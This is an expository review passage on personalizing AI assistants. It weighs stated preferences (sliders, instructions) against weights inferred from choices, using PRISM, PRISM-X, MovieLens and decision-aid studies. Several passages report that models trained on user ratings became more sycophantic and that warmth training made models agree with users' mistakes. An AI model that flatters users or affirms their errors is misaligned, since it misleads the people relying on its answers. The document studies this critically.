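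The seven perception scores are highly correlated across models, but two checks suggest that this result reflects specific attributes rather than a general sense of which models are good. When the researchers matched each priority with the scores for a different attribute, the average γ was −0.06. When they removed each model's overall quality from its scores, the average was still clearly positive, at 0.29. Someone who uses a slider to prioritize safety therefore tends to favor models that others see as safe. The effect is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation.

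### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants had no slider for length, but some mentioned it in written comments after their conversations. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers. At least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. A human coder confirmed about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged. The rules missed roughly four out of five requests, mostly indirect ones, such as requests for more examples.

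People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. By this estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a length weight about 3 points lower than someone who never mentioned length. The average weight is 5.56, so that person would probably still rate longer answers somewhat higher. They may want short answers in general but still like the extra content when they see it.

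The pattern also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it can't come entirely from people describing ratings they had just given. Requests had no detectable relation to ratings in the same conversation. This may be because people comment on the answers they happened to get, so someone who asks for a shorter answer may have just picked a long one.

Knowing people's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably improve predictions of the length weight beyond what these requests provided. However, people who rated "reflecting their values" as highly important in absolute terms rewarded length less, which the researchers hadn't expected.

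### Predicting the next choice

Knowing someone's stated priorities would help an assistant only if they helped predict which answers the person will like. Chen and colleagues tested this on held-out conversations. A model with one set of weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. The researchers then added one kind of personal information at a time.

| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
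|---|---|---|
| Importance sliders, applied to the text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Importance sliders, applied to other people's perceptions | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Written comments from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the person rated highly before | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| More flexible model, no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

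Using the best personal information corrected about one pair in 770, while using the better general model corrected about one in 90. That model was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can capture how one feature's effect depends on another. Some personal information lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned patterns that didn't hold for new people.

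The gain from written comments is also uncertain. Its interval only just excludes zero, and none of the intervals are corrected for the 12 comparisons in the full test. Similarly, in PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the participants, training on one person's data gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's.

### Stated tastes in fiction

The second dataset, *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), has fewer people but many more choices from each. Sixty readers described their reading habits and favorite genres, and rated how important 12 qualities were to them, such as rich characters, original style and surprising plots. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of literary passages of about 150 words. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance, so there was plenty of individual taste to predict.

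Chung and colleagues conclude that the survey answers were of limited use. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.7% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers was 63.4% accurate for readers whose choices it had never seen. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

This gap is probably overstated. The researchers tested the first model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, and each test set had only ten pairs. If they picked the best round separately for each test set, a model that guessed at random, independently in each round, would average about 74%. In practice the guesses wouldn't be fully independent, so the inflation should be smaller. A simpler model, also trained on the reader's own choices but without this selection, reached 62.4%, the same accuracy as the best survey-based model on new choices by readers in its training data.

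The survey-based model doesn't clearly show the value of stated preferences either. It started from weights shared by all readers and adjusted them using the survey answers and demographics. Part of its accuracy must come from tastes that most readers share, but we can't tell how much because there was no version without the survey answers.

A better comparison is with language models that predicted a reader's choices after seeing five earlier ones. Adding the survey and demographic information raised their accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, to at most 59%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 61.4% with this information and no examples.

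The survey and the choices also measured somewhat different things. There isn't much plot in 150 words, so a reader who accurately said they cared about surprising plots would still have to choose based on something else, such as style.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor measures?

PRISM has the same problem, because counting numbers and capitalized words doesn't separate true answers from false ones. A participant could care about factuality and reward it every time without favoring answers with higher counts. The count also had almost no relation to how factual participants found their chosen answer, while longer answers seemed more factual to them. The near-zero result for text measures is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want.

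Other people's perceptions are closer to what participants probably meant by words like "safe" or "helpful", which may explain the better match. But they are also averages over many raters, so they contain less random error than a measure of a single answer, and they cover only the answers that raters had chosen as best. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations with their data.

PRISM also has too few ratings per person to show how well individuals know their own weights. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person to infer nine weights, while PRISM has an average of 21 rated answers per person for 12 features. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the correlation between the two estimates averaged about 0.02. The correlations were just as low in simulations where people did have stable differences of realistic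 size.

People seem to weight attributes differently, especially length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal, but six conversations aren't enough to identify who those people are.

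Stated and rewarded weights can also differ because people reward different things in different conversations. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single slider position would therefore be wrong for some requests, even if the user knew what they wanted each time. Stated importance may also change over time, and PRISM measured it only once.

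Participants were better at reporting their impressions. When they rated an answer as creative, for example, they also tended to say they chose it for its creativity. Their stated reasons were linked far more strongly to their impressions than to any text feature (0.55 against 0.05 or less, on a scale similar to a correlation). But they rated their impressions and reasons at the same time, after the conversation, so some may have tried to be consistent.

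The range problem also affects inferred weights, so the weight on length may not apply to current assistants. PRISM instructed its models to write at most 50 words, and the median answer had 57. About 13% of answers hit a limit and stopped mid-sentence. In that range, a longer answer is often just more complete. Among answers of several hundred words, extra length could count for much less, or count against an answer.

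PRISM's importance sliders also have the range problem, since they don't specify how much the answers differ. If almost all the answers are safe enough for a user, that user could rate safety as very important but never have a reason to choose an answer based on it.

The survey had no slider for length, so the study can't show how well people would set one. But people's comments about length matched their ratings well, so Chen and colleagues consider direct questions about length and other visible features promising. If they are right, people may set ChatGPT's options for emojis and for headers and lists more accurately than its option for warmth, which is closer to the abstract attributes in PRISM.

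## Do people later endorse the settings they chose?

A person endorses a setting if they still approve of it after seeing its results, the alternatives or its later consequences, each of which needs its own test. Even if a setting matches what someone rewards today, they might give it up after using it for a month.

### Four tests of endorsement

Suppose someone turns up the brevity setting and asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. They get a 50-word answer that leaves out the warning about bleach.

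| Test | Question for this user | What a favorable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | Do you like this answer? | They might like the longer answer more |
| Blind preference | Which of these two answers do you prefer? (The settings behind them are hidden.) | The preference may not last |
| Repeated choice | A month later, with the slider back at neutral, where do you put it? | They may not know what the setting has cost them |
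| Informed approval | Bleach has ruined your carpet, and the longer answer warned against it. Would you choose this setting again? | One bad outcome can make a sensible setting look wrong, and one good outcome can do the reverse |

Blind comparisons and repeated choices can disagree. A user may pick the longer answer in a blind comparison and still choose high brevity every month, because long answers are pleasant to read occasionally but not thirty times a day. In that case, the repeated choice is probably the better guide to what the user wants.

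As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tracked assistant users over several weeks to see whether they still approved of the settings they chose. The nearest direct evidence comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films.

### Tuning a list of films

In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (2015), Harper, Xu and colleagues gave MovieLens users buttons such as "more popular" and "less popular" to adjust their list of recommended films. Each press changed the list at once, so users could see whether it was getting better. Users said the adjusted lists were more helpful, fit their preferences better and had a more appropriate level of popularity than the original lists. Most wanted more popular films, a minority wanted more obscure ones, and some kept the list much as it was.

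This is evidence that users liked the lists immediately. Harper's summary of the study gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and it doesn't mention whether users knew which list was which. Users who had just adjusted a list may have rated it higher partly because they had put work into it.

Tuning can also raise ratings by chance. Suppose a user tries five equally good versions of a list, and their momentary impressions vary with a standard deviation of one point on a rating scale. The highest of the five impressions will be about 1.2 points too high on average. A user who settles on that version will rate it well above the original, but the advantage will be gone when they look again a week later.

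Most users moved in the same direction, so a better default might have given many of them part of the benefit without any buttons. To measure how much the personal settings added, researchers would have to compare each user's tuned list with one tuned to the average user's taste.

### Settling on an algorithm

A second MovieLens study, *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015), covered a longer period, with five months of logs from 3,005 existing users. The site randomly started each user on one of three algorithms, and a menu let them switch at any time, including to a fourth. Users chose between whole algorithms rather than setting weights.

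About a quarter of the users (748) switched algorithms at least once. The median switcher made three changes, the first within ten minutes of starting to use the new site and the last within 18 hours. Of those who switched, 63% made all their changes in a single visit. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that users typically experimented early, found an algorithm they were satisfied with, and kept it.

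This comes closest to repeated choice, but people could keep their algorithm without choosing it again because the site never reset the menu. Many also had few chances to change their minds. The 44% of switchers who changed algorithms only during their first visit came back a median of two more times.

Leaving a setting unchanged can be misleading evidence that a user endorses it. The 2,257 people who never switched, three quarters of users, kept an algorithm the site had assigned at random. Among those who tried an alternative, 72% ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. With three starting algorithms, about two thirds would do so if the starting point had no influence on the final choice. Ekstrand and colleagues found that the starting algorithm affected whether people experimented, but not which algorithm they settled on once they did.

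Defaults may therefore matter mainly because most people never look at the alternatives. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who has left warmth on Default for a year may be satisfied with it or may never have opened the Characteristics menu.

The study also contains something close to a blind preference test. Users saw only code names and short descriptions, and the two main personalized algorithms, "Wizard" and "Warrior", were both described as "based on ratings". Anyone choosing between them had to judge by the films or the code names. More people settled on Wizard, though many preferred Warrior. Comparisons with the third starting algorithm are less informative, because the menu called it "Peasant" and described it as "non-personalized".

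Longer use may also have changed what people liked. In an earlier one-time comparison, *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014) found that people were less satisfied with lists containing more unfamiliar films and had no measurable preference between the algorithms later named Wizard and Warrior. In the five-month study, more people chose Wizard even though it recommended less popular films. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar recommendations put people off at first and may become welcome with experience. If so, a single session would undervalue any setting whose benefits take time to notice. However, Wizard also predicted users' ratings more accurately, so novelty may not be why more people chose it.

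### The same instructions two years later

In 2023, participants in the original PRISM study wrote a few sentences describing how an AI should behave. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them their own text and asked whether it still represented their preferences. This part of the study did not use the importance sliders.

Of these participants, 92% agreed or strongly agreed with their old instructions. The researchers then invited them to edit the instructions until they reflected their current preferences, and 47% changed something, so at least 39% agreed with their old instructions and then edited them. The average edit was small, at 121 characters. Some people only corrected the wording, while others softened a rule, replaced it or added a new one.

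Kirk and colleagues sorted the preferences into 20 topics, and only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. This stability is notable because the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% at the follow-up.

PRISM-X meets a lenient standard for repeated choice, because people who reread their own words have a reason to agree with them, and few would disown a request for honest and unbiased answers. Asking participants to write new instructions before they saw the old ones would have been a stricter test. Broad principles also don't specify trade-offs, so someone could stand by "be accurate and concise" for two years while changing their mind several times about how much accuracy to give up for brevity. The researchers also hadn't given participants an assistant that followed the instructions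 in the meantime, so people were judging the instructions without having seen their results.

### Changed preference or noise?

People's answers are less stable when they involve trade-offs. In Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions listed eight features of each patient, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependents. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognize them.

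On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the features favored different options. Someone guessing at random would do so only 34% to 38% of the time with this many repetitions, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the most common one. On the least stable comparisons, people were therefore more than half as inconsistent as if they had been guessing.

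Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, in effect inferring new weights each time. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement between models is estimation error, because 60 choices are few for estimating eight weights.

The clearest sign of real change came from 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. In three of four tests, models trained on one of their sessions became worse at predicting their later choices as time passed. The paper also reports that this group's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but its measure is a running total of the squared changes between sessions, so it can't decrease.

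Other participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by fatigue, but that choices alone are often not enough to distinguish the two.

The same problem would arise with a slider. If a user sets brevity to 0.6 one week and 0.7 the next, they may have changed their mind or may have no settled preference between the two. Researchers would have to know how much the user's choice varies within a day before concluding that the user no longer endorses the first setting. Preferences about an assistant's style could be more stable than preferences about kidney allocation, because many people read AI answers every day and few think about allocating kidneys.

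### Regret after medical decisions

Medical decision aids, which are booklets or programs that explain treatment options, provide evidence about consequences. In some, patients weight attributes such as survival and side effects, and researchers can ask months later whether the patients regret their choices.

In *The Impact of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid*, Feldman-Stewart, Brundage and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 156 men with early-stage prostate cancer to one of two versions of a computer program. Both versions gave the same information, but one also had exercises in which patients ranked the attributes that affected their decision and used bars to set each attribute's relative weight. The regret scale ran from 5 (none) to 25.

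| Average regret | Information only | Information and weighting exercises |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 months | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| After more than a year | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Only the later difference was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.047), so a study that ended at the earlier follow-up would have missed it. The difference arose because average regret increased in the group without the exercises and stayed the same in the group with them. *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid* (Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the trial, reports that the earlier follow-up took place three months after treatment ended.

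This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring informed approval, because by then the men had lived with the results of their treatment. But they were rating the treatment rather than the weights. The difference is also small (1.3 points on a scale with a range of 20), and it may be partly or wholly due to marriage, which could affect how people feel about a treatment a year later. Of the men who did the exercises, 86% were married, against 72% of those who didn't.

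*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them. Regret was lower in a trial with 743 prostate cancer patients, but it didn't change in a trial with 374 women choosing a treatment for abnormal bleeding or in one with 710 pregnant women deciding about prenatal tests. Across the trials that measured it, the methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' stated values by 4 percentage points. This result doesn't show whether patients later stood by those values.

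Immediate reactions to these aids are a poor substitute for later ones. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* reports that average conflict scores among 880 German patients fell from 37.5 before using a program to 20.1 right after. An earlier randomized trial of the same program found no effect after four weeks. In Feldman-Stewart and colleagues' trial, conflict immediately fell by about 8 points in both groups, so the weighting exercises can't explain the drop.

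People can also be about equally satisfied with very different results. In Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues' *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support* (2016), 1,447 Australian men used sliders to weight the attributes of a screening test for prostate cancer. A program combined their weights with the probability of each outcome and recommended for or against the test. Some men had to weight five fixed attributes, including survival and needless biopsies. The rest could choose which attributes to weight from a list of ten, which included those five and others such as anticipated regret.

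The program recommended the test to 5% of the men with fixed attributes and 62% of the men who could choose. Yet the men who could choose rated the quality of their decision only slightly higher, and the two groups did not differ in whether they intended to have the test. So in at least one group, many men must have intended something other than what the program recommended based on their own weights. Their satisfaction right after using the sliders is little evidence that they endorsed the recommendation their weights produced.

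### How far does this carry over to assistants?

The men with cancer in Feldman-Stewart and colleagues' trial spent 60 to 90 minutes on the program before making one serious decision that may be impossible to reverse. Few people would spend that long on a brevity slider. Users can also change the slider after any bad answer, so lasting regret about the setting seems less likely. However, the setting affects every answer until it is changed, and the harm may be spread over hundreds of conversations in which no single answer seems bad enough to prompt a change.

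Patients' weights also changed as they used the aids. IPDAS's *Chapter D*, part of an international set of standards for decision aids, describes a study of patients with early-stage prostate cancer who had already discussed their decision with two specialists. Almost all of them revised the attributes they said affected their decision. If people form their weights partly by working with the options, a user's first slider setting is provisional, and a later change may show that they have learned something.

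The longer studies of assistants tested other questions:

- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. The researchers decided whether the assistant was personalized, and users did not choose any settings.
- *Say It My Way* (2026) is a diary study of blind people who customized an assistant that describes images. The assistant forgot their preferences after every session, so the study couldn't show which ones they would have kept.
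- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people used an AI daily for a month. The researchers varied what people talked about, not how the AI answered.

### When approval is misleading

Akbulut and colleagues found that changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed came more from repeated use than from personalization. So if users approve of their settings more after a week, they may just have become used to the assistant. A control group with assigned settings would show how much of the increase came from users' own choices.

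Using an assistant can also change the preferences by which people judge it. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may not last. But if a warm assistant makes people want more warmth, the setting partly causes their later approval, so that approval isn't independent evidence that the setting was right for them.

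Some attributes please users at first but harm them later. In PRISM-X, people rated more sycophantic answers higher without knowing which model had written them. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models for warmth made them less accurate. A user could therefore like a warm assistant immediately, prefer it in a blind comparison and choose the same setting every month without learning that it had agreed with some of their mistakes.

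Informed approval is the only one of the four tests that could reveal this, and it works only if someone tells the user about the errors. Researchers could count the errors at each warmth level on the user's own past questions and show the user the results. The user could then decide whether the added warmth was worth the additional errors.

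## Is it better to ask people for weights or infer them from behavior?

A system can estimate a person's weights from the answers they pick, rate or complain about, instead of asking the person to set them. It can then apply those weights just as it would apply weights set with a slider.

Asking works better at the start because a stated weight takes effect with the first message, when the system has no behavior to learn from. The user can see the number and change it back if the answers get worse. People can also state preferences their behavior doesn't yet reflect. For example, someone who enjoys long answers may want to spend less time reading them.

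Inferring weights works better than asking when people don't know their own weights. The user only has to recognize the better answer, without knowing how far apart the scores are or at what weight one answer overtakes another. Inference can also find attributes that nobody thought to put on a slider. In the PRISM ratings, for example, length had the largest weight, although the survey never asked about it. Inference also works for people who never open a settings menu, like the three quarters of MovieLens users who never tried another algorithm.

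### Estimating weights from choices

The usual method is logistic regression on pairs of answers. It assumes that the probability of picking the first answer over the second is

P(first) = σ( w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ ),

where each d is the first answer's score on an attribute minus the second's, and σ converts any number into a probability. The regression finds the weights that make the user's actual choices most probable.

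Suppose a user sees ten pairs like responses A and B from the earlier example, in which one answer leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.6 on brevity. The user picks the more helpful answer seven times. In ten other pairs, the answers are equally brief and one leads by 0.3 on helpfulness, and the user picks that one eight times. The best-fitting weights satisfy

0.3w₁ − 0.6w₂ = log(7/3) = 0.85

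0.3w₁ = log(8/2) = 1.39

so w₁ is 4.6 and w₂ is 0.9. Dividing both by their sum gives weights of 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.16 for brevity. This could be the same user who set helpfulness to 0.6, got B, and would have preferred A. With the inferred weights the system returns A, and the user never has to learn that the switch comes at 2/3.

The sum of the raw weights, 5.5, also reflects how consistently the user chose, with more consistent choices giving a larger sum. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 removes this information.

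Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of the weights. If the user had picked the more helpful answer six times instead of seven in the first set, the helpfulness weight would be 0.74 instead of 0.84. Developers therefore often add a penalty that keeps the weights small unless the choices clearly support larger ones.

### Learning the attributes as well

The regression needs a score for each attribute. Reward factorization learns the scores too, from many people's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared factors:

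reward for user i = λᵢ₁φ₁ + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ.

A network computes the factor scores φ from the prompt and the answer alone, so only the weights λ differ between users. The training data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and a 1 or 0 for the user's choice. A matrix decomposition of this table provides starting values, and training then adjusts the factors and weights together to fit the choices. For a new user, the system keeps the factors fixed and estimates only the weights, using the same logistic regression as above.

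After each choice, the system also picks the next pair to show, selecting the one whose predicted outcome could change most given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. With pairs selected this way, 15 choices worked as well as more than 40 choices between randomly selected pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues put the number needed at 10 to 20.

In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices from which the system learned their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. They picked the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

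People clearly liked the adapted answers, but the test didn't compare them with answers adapted to the average user's weights or to another volunteer's. If most volunteers wanted more detail than GPT-4o gave, for example, using one set of weights for everyone might have won nearly as often.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared inferred weights with written instructions. Answers that followed the PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI should behave beat unpersonalized answers 61.9% of the time, while answers based on inferred weights beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Language models playing the participants both made the choices and judged the answers, which weakens this evidence for inference because the weights were inferred from the same kind of simulated user that later graded the results. Personalization also accounts for only part of the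 advantage. Inferred weights beat a reward model with no personal weights by only about 10 points, so that model probably did better than the written descriptions too.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for the people they imitate. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations that the participant had ranked. It picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked choice 69% of the time.

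Results on real choices are much less impressive. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the human ratings in PRISM. A reward model with no personal weights predicted 60.1% of choices. Three earlier personalized methods scored between 59.2% and 60.8%, and the paper's own method scored 61.8%. In a separate test on simulated users with very diverse tastes, Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users, compared with 90.5% for new users from the model without personal weights.

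Lee, Kweon and colleagues' method estimates how uncertain each user's weights are by representing the user as a range of plausible preferences, which is wide when the user has made few or inconsistent choices. It also keeps each estimate close to patterns found in other users. On PRISM, the method reduced the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. For someone with only five or six conversations, the average in PRISM, knowing how uncertain the estimate is may be more useful than the extra 1.7 points of accuracy.

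### A slider against two kinds of inference

Only one study seems to have compared asking and inferring directly, with real users of the same chatbot. Bo and colleagues had 14 people from the United States and Canada complete four tasks: choosing gifts, planning a vacation, finding a restaurant and picking recipes. Each task had one preference to control, such as budget versus luxury for gifts. Before the tasks, participants rated each of their four preferences from 1 to 10. They then used a different interface for each task, in random order:

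- With the slider, they set the steering strength themselves and could change it at any time.
- With calibration, they compared two answers written at different strengths. After each choice, the program moved the less preferred strength toward the other one. It stopped after two or three rounds, when the two answers seemed about equal.
- With learning from messages, the program adjusted the strength whenever someone expressed dissatisfaction. "They're too expensive" would move it toward budget.
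- With prompting, the chatbot had no steering, and participants typed whatever they wanted it to consider.

The researchers measured how strongly each answer expressed the preference and compared this with the participant's rating.

| Interface | Correlation between rating and answers | Participants' favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration by choices | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning from messages | 0.26 | 5 |
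| Prompting only | 0.11 | 0 |

The last two correlations aren't statistically significant, even though the analysis left out the first two turns of those conversations to give the chatbot time to adapt. Calibration did better than the slider on this measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 would normally have a p-value of about 0.1. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so each answer must have been counted separately. Answers to the same person resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

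The comparison is also somewhat unfair to inference. A rating from 1 to 10 is a stated preference, much like a slider position. Someone who misjudged their taste for luxury would probably make the same mistake on both, and the slider would still be counted as a good match. In a fairer test, participants would compare the final answers without knowing which interface had produced them.

Calibration's high score is also puzzling because the strengths it settled on had almost no correlation (0.04) with what the answers expressed, so they can't explain why the answers matched people's ratings. After calibration gave one participant a strong budget setting, they repeatedly asked for luxury gifts such as "reputable or designer options". Bo and colleagues conclude that people used prompts to correct bad calibrations. The score of 0.59 therefore reflects both calibration and typing. Yet typing alone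 did worst, which suggests that chance also played a part. Each person did only one task with each interface, so only three or four people used any given combination of task and interface.

Ratings of satisfaction, control and likelihood of future use did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but participants expected all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better than the one without steering. The favorites in the table are the interfaces each person said they were most likely to use again. None of the 14 participants chose prompting alone, which would have about a 2% chance of happening if they had picked at random. Their choices were split too evenly among the other three to show that one is better.

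The interviews explain the split better than the ratings do. People who preferred the slider wanted to control the chatbot directly. Some who preferred having the chatbot learn from their messages wanted to write down their thoughts and let the system work out the rest. One participant saw an advantage in calibration over the other methods, because a person and a chatbot may mean different things by "luxury" and comparing examples avoids having to agree on a definition.

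All of these results come from a model with 9 billion parameters and a simple learning method that used only the sentiment and direction of the latest message. A stronger language model could draw on the whole conversation, but that is also hard. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 were 40% to 55% accurate at inferring preferences that users had only implied in earlier conversations. The models tested did worse when preferences changed or went against stereotypes. Newer models may do better, but errors of this kind would hurt people with unusual preferences most.

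### Personal data against pooled data

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested inference on far more people. Each of the 530 participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a personal code for each user, a mix of shared components in proportions that fit that user's ratings. The third was the original Llama model. The fourth received a prompt with either the user's demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of their stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

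| Model | Picked as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompt about the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings at all, and the personal code added only 1.5 points on the 0-to-100 rating scale. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each model first after the conversation was not. Compared with the original model, participants would have paid 43 cents more a week for the personal version and 33 cents more for the pooled one. The small benefit from personalization fits the prediction test by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in which personal information of any kind hardly helped.

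The gain may be small because each person had provided little data two years earlier. The pooled model may also have already learned some personal preferences indirectly. People who ask about different topics want different things, and a model can adapt to the topic without information about the user. If participants returned to their old topics, the pooled model could serve them well without a personal code.

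Stated preferences may still be useful despite the poor result for prompts. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, and an extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being picked by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. The prompts were also basic, and larger commercial models probably make better use of such prompts.

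A more serious problem for inference is that training on ratings made the models more sycophantic. A language model scored every conversation for several traits from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models together scored 0.5 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.6 points higher on acting like a friend. Participants rated both traits favorably. With length and the other traits held constant, one more point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. Inference can catch attributes that nobody named, including sycophancy, which many users would reject if they saw it on a slider. Personalization itself doesn't explain the increase, since the pooled model learned from the same kind of ratings.

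The kind of behavior the system learns from also matters. People's ratings and the prices they would pay indicated the same favorite model 72% of the time. Passive signals, such as which model a person wrote to first and how much they wrote, matched their explicit preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A system that infers weights from engagement would therefore often learn something other than what people say they prefer.

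After the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalizing an AI on usefulness, comfort and autonomy. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for passive methods. Participants found chat history useful but felt it gave them less control. They liked the use of psychological traits and physiological responses least.

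This result favors asking people for input, but not necessarily asking them for weights, because the survey also counts a system as active if it infers weights from deliberate ratings or choices. People seem to object more to inference from information they didn't knowingly provide for that purpose than to inference itself.

### Inferring weights from the prompt

A system can also infer weights without learning anything about the user. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that people struggle to choose the right weights for each request, such as how much honesty should count against harmlessness in a question about a sensitive political topic. They trained a small network to choose the weights from the prompt alone, much as ArmoRM's gating network does.

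The training targets come from answers that people preferred. Reward models score each of these answers on every attribute, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / ( exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ) ),

where τ controls how much the largest score dominates. The network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt. At each step of the main training, the language model is rewarded according to the weights for that prompt.

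A high score on an attribute doesn't mean the attribute is important, though. Suppose two answers both score 3 on honesty, and people prefer the one that scores 2 on helpfulness over the one that scores 0. With τ = 1, the formula gives honesty a weight of 0.73 and helpfulness 0.27, even though the answers differed only in helpfulness. The weights also depend on each reward model's scale.

Even so, the method did well on automatic tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with prompt-based weights won 47.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, while one trained with equal weights won 41.4%. On the harder Arena-Hard test, they won 63.5% and 44.2% against an older GPT-4 model. Some of this gap may come from a weak baseline, since the equal-weight model did worse on Arena-Hard than a model with only supervised fine-tuning (48.5%). GPT-4o judged the answers, and no users took part.

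Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that prompt-based weights are better than fixed ones, but their theorem only gives a lower limit on each method's error. A method whose lower limit is near zero could still have a large error, so the theorem can't establish which method is better.

Like ArmoRM's weights, these weights don't depend on who is asking, so the method is best suited to providing a default, which the paper suggests for users with no explicit preference. One slider position can't suit every conversation, but the method could help with this if a user's slider shifted each prompt's default instead of replacing it.

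### Equal weights as a baseline

Equal weights can be set without asking people or inferring anything from their behavior, and they can be hard to beat. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. It predicted how professors would later rate the students from three facts known at admission, which were their test scores, their grades and how selective their college was. Weights fitted to half of the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the rest. Equal weights on the standardized predictors gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated only 0.19 with the later ratings, though that figure comes from 23 students.

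Fitted weights can do poorly because they pick up chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes reports that they need at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases. Five attributes would take 75 to 100 rated answers from each user, and the 12 features in the PRISM analysis would take 180 to 240. That analysis had about 21 rated answers per person, and PRISM as a whole has about 46. This rule applies to ordinary regression, so methods that also use data from other users can work with fewer. The rule helps explain why models fitted to pooled data do well while personal weights add so little. Preference Orchestrator could beat equal weights because it learned from tens of thousands of examples, more than any single user provides.

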